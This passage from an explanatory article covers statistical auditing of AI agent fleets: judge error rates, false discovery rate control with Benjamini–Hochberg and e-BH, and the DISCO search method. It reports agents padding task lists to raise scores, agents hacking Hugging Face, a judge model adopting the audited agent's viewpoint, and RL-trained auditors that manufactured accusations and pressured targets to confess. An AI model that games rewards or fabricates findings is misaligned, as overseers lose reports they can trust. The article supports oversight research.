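Changing the prompt reduced one kind of error in the small model but increased the other. The larger model did better, although with 35 failures its false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The fixed rules were best because they encoded the two known ways of cheating. They could not detect a new one, but Gemini did not flag one either. When an agent padded its list with extra, easy orders to raise its score, Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of 25 such runs.

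A judge can also be too lenient because it accepts the agent's account. After a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, METR used AI models to investigate. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of its analysis models often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Such a bias is likely to affect a judge's verdicts on many agents in the same way, so its errors may be correlated even if the agents are independent.

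### Turning unreliable alarms into a reliable list

An auditor can accuse agents accurately even when most of the judge's individual alarms are false. Suppose each agent in the fleet of 10,000 has 100 sessions, and the 100 deviators misbehave in 20% of theirs. The judge again flags 98% of misbehaving sessions and 5% of innocent ones. On average, an innocent agent gets 5 flags and a deviator about 24. The auditor computes each agent's p-value from its number of flags, just as for skipped confirmations, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%.

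FDR control sets the threshold for accusing an agent at 14 flags. About 99 deviators and 5 innocent agents reach it, so less than 5% of the accused agents are innocent. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent from session to session and that its false-positive rate is 5%.

If the judge flags 7% of innocent sessions but the auditor assumes 5%, the list includes about 224 innocent agents, who make up 69% of it, much as happened with the mislabelled confirmations. This gap is small compared with the differences between judges that Quan and colleagues measured. The auditor therefore needs to measure the false positive rate on innocent sessions from the fleet under audit, using the same judge and prompt, and check whether the rate differs between kinds of work.

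### Auditors trained to accuse

Besides reading logs, an AI auditor may question an agent, set up situations for it and decide what to try next. Developers can train an auditor to do this better, but Rosu and Wang (2026) found that such training can also teach it to make false accusations (*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published on Anthropic's research blog).

Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained as auditors by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for each attempt. One earned more when its investigation of an ordinary model produced more concerning results. The other investigated models whose instructions contained a planted behaviour, and its reward was all-or-nothing. Both learned to get the reward without doing the work, by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions they hadn't established. The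 version rewarded for concerning results pressed the models it investigated to confess.

These auditors were rewarded for successful accusations and not penalized for false ones. An audit can also go wrong before any statistical analysis. If an auditor pressures an agent until it says something incriminating, a p-value based on that conversation is meaningless unless the auditor put innocent reference agents under the same pressure.

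Rosu and Wang had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. They also had to include targets with no planted behaviour to keep false positives low. In the best version, these targets made up half of the training. That version scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false positives. It mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the situation and treating the target's answers as data.

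That is an excellent score for an audit of one model, but a fleet would need a stricter standard. If it means the auditor wrongly accuses 0.4% of innocent targets, an audit of the running fleet would accuse about 40 innocent agents. Even if the audit caught all 100 deviators, 28% of its accusations would be false.

### Searching one model for patterns of behaviour

The most direct tests of FDR control with AI auditors come from a different task, which Madras and colleagues call behaviour discovery. An auditor sends a limited number of queries to a single target model and reports patterns in its behaviour. Each pattern corresponds to a null hypothesis, such as "when asked for pictures of cats in kitchens, the model draws orange cats at least 40% of the time". One picture of a black cat would be very little evidence against this hypothesis. To reject it, the auditor has to show that the model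 draws orange cats less than 40% of the time.

The experiments covered two text tasks and three image tasks. In one text task, the auditor looked for dishes for which the target wrote longer recipes in French than in English. In one image task, it looked for prompts that led the target to draw right-handed people disproportionately often. There is no list of a model's true behaviours to check the findings against, so the researchers retested each finding with 100 new queries and used Storey's method to estimate the false discovery rate from the p-values.

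They began with five search methods that rely on a language model's judgement and use no statistical tests. Averaged over all tasks, each method had an FDR of about 40% or more. They then added e-BH, with a 10% FDR target, as a final filter.

| How the auditor searches | FDR alone, text | FDR alone, images | FDR with e-BH, text | FDR with e-BH, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the target about itself | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
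| Sends a fixed range of queries | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Sends the fixed range several times | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Invents unusual cases as it goes | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Investigates and keeps a research log | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

FDR varied widely between auditors, which the averages don't show. On the recipe task, the method that invents unusual cases had an FDR of 0.83 with a Gemini model as auditor and 0.08 with a Claude model, although both were examining a Gemini model.

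The e-BH filter works by separating the search from the test. The auditor spends half of its queries looking for patterns in whatever way it likes, then spends the other half testing each pattern on new data. It converts each p-value to an e-value with the calibrator

e = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The auditor reports only the patterns that survive e-BH.

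This reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. The filter also failed to keep the FDR at the intended level in some cases. On the task about right-handed people, the FDR was still 0.29 when the auditor had asked the target about itself. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the patterns the language models proposed were not valid, testable hypotheses.

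### How DISCO works

Part of the lost power comes from fixing the number of hypotheses in advance. An auditor who allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 25 faces e-BH thresholds four times higher than necessary. Using the number actually tested would lower the thresholds, but that number can depend on the results.

Suppose an auditor with a 10% target tests hypotheses one at a time and stops as soon as e-BH would report one. The first hypothesis needs an e-value of 10, the second needs 20 to be reported alone, and so on. If all the nulls are true and the auditor bets everything on just reaching each threshold, the bets succeed with probability 1/10, 1/20, 1/30 and so on. With up to 20 hypotheses, the auditor makes a false discovery 31% of the time. The number of hypotheses tested is smallest when an early bet succeeds, so dividing by it no longer gives a fair correction.

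DISCO, short for Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened *e*-processes, uses the actual count but restricts how the auditor searches:

1. Choose a hypothesis, either a new one or one that has been tested before and is not frozen.
2. Send the target a batch of new queries related to it and compute a p-value from the answers.
3. Convert the p-value to an e-value and multiply the hypothesis's running e-process by it.
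4. Freeze the hypothesis, so that the auditor can't test it again, if its e-process has reached a fixed maximum or it has been tested a fixed number of times. In the experiments with language and image models, these limits were 50 and three rounds.
5. When the queries run out, apply e-BH using the number of hypotheses actually tested.

When choosing what to test next, the auditor also can't see the target's answers or the exact value of any e-process. It sees only which of a few ranges, or bins, each e-process is in, such as below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, or 50 and above. Once these bins are known, the exact value of a true null's e-process gives no further information about how many other hypotheses the auditor will test, so lucky results can't loosen the threshold through that count.

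The proof splits the FDR into two parts, depending on whether the e-process of any true null reaches the maximum. With two bins, below the maximum and at or above it, the bound is

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K̄ × P_H

E_A is the average value of a true null's e-process given that it has stayed below the maximum. If this average varies with the number of rounds, the bound uses the largest average. P_H is the probability that a true null's e-process reaches the maximum within the permitted rounds, and K̄ is the largest number of hypotheses the auditor could test. The auditor can calculate E_A and P_H by simulation before starting, then adjust the level of e-BH to meet the target. For typical settings and an α of 0.05, the bound ranged from 0.046 to 0.11.

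A second bound uses the results of the run itself. It counts every hypothesis that reached the maximum as real, so the e-BH threshold can be looser when more hypotheses reach it. This bound holds only if no true null reached the maximum. In the experiments, the chance that one did was at most about 3% on average, so a 10% target under this bound corresponds to an overall FDR of up to about 13%.

Both bounds require valid p-values with a known distribution under the null. They also require each of the target's answers to depend only on the current query, which may not hold if a provider updates the model during the audit.

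### Results at a 10% target

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with two other methods that build up e-processes one batch at a time. One applies e-BH with the maximum number of hypotheses fixed in advance. The other reports any hypothesis whose e-process reaches 10, without correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Method | FDR, text | True discoveries, text | FDR, images | True discoveries, images |
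|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| e-BH with a fixed maximum | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.00 | 4.1 |
| No correction | 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than e-BH with a fixed maximum. It also found far more than any of the heuristic searches filtered by e-BH, the best of which averaged 3.0 true patterns on text and 2.7 on images. The advantage disappeared on the hardest task, finding visual patterns that the target could reflect accurately, where DISCO and the fixed-maximum method each found about one true pattern.

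Hiding the details from the auditor did not hurt the search. One variant of DISCO let the auditor see the exact e-processes and the target's answers, but gave a weaker guarantee. It made 5.3 true discoveries on text, while the three-bin version, which hid these details, made 8.9. The two were nearly equal on images.

The uncorrected method did surprisingly well with real models, probably because the language models proposed many real patterns, which left few chances for a false one to reach an e-value of 10. In a separate simulation, where only a small fraction of many possible hypotheses were true, the uncorrected method exceeded its FDR target, while DISCO and e-BH with a fixed maximum stayed within theirs. A fleet in which 1% of agents deviate is closer to the simulation, so the good result with real models doesn't justify skipping the correction.

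### From one model to a fleet

DISCO tests many possible behaviours of one unchanging model, whereas a fleet audit tests many agents against their claimed policies. The fleet auditor usually knows how many agents there are, so an adaptive count helps little. The freezing rule would also need to change, because with κ = 1/2, a maximum of 50 and three rounds, a true null reaches the maximum with probability at least 0.0005. For 10,000 agents, the second term of the FDR bound would be more than 5, so the bound would guarantee nothing, since the FDR cannot exceed 1. Stopped e-BH has no such term and suits a fleet of known size better.

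DISCO could be more useful for examining a single suspicious agent, which might deviate in ways the auditor hasn't listed in advance. The separation of search from testing also applies to whole fleets. A language model can read some of the logs and nominate suspects by any method, however biased, as long as the auditor then tests them on new or sealed sessions.

METR, Hall and Thompson, and Transluce measured how judges perform on individual records, and Madras and colleagues controlled the FDR over the behaviours of one model at a time. None of them applied Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH or an online procedure to a fleet of agents. Gauthier and colleagues came closer with FDR-controlled monitors, but tested them only in simulations of a small game. The best precedent for an FDR-controlled audit of conduct on this scale is still the study of nearly 3,000 New York police officers.
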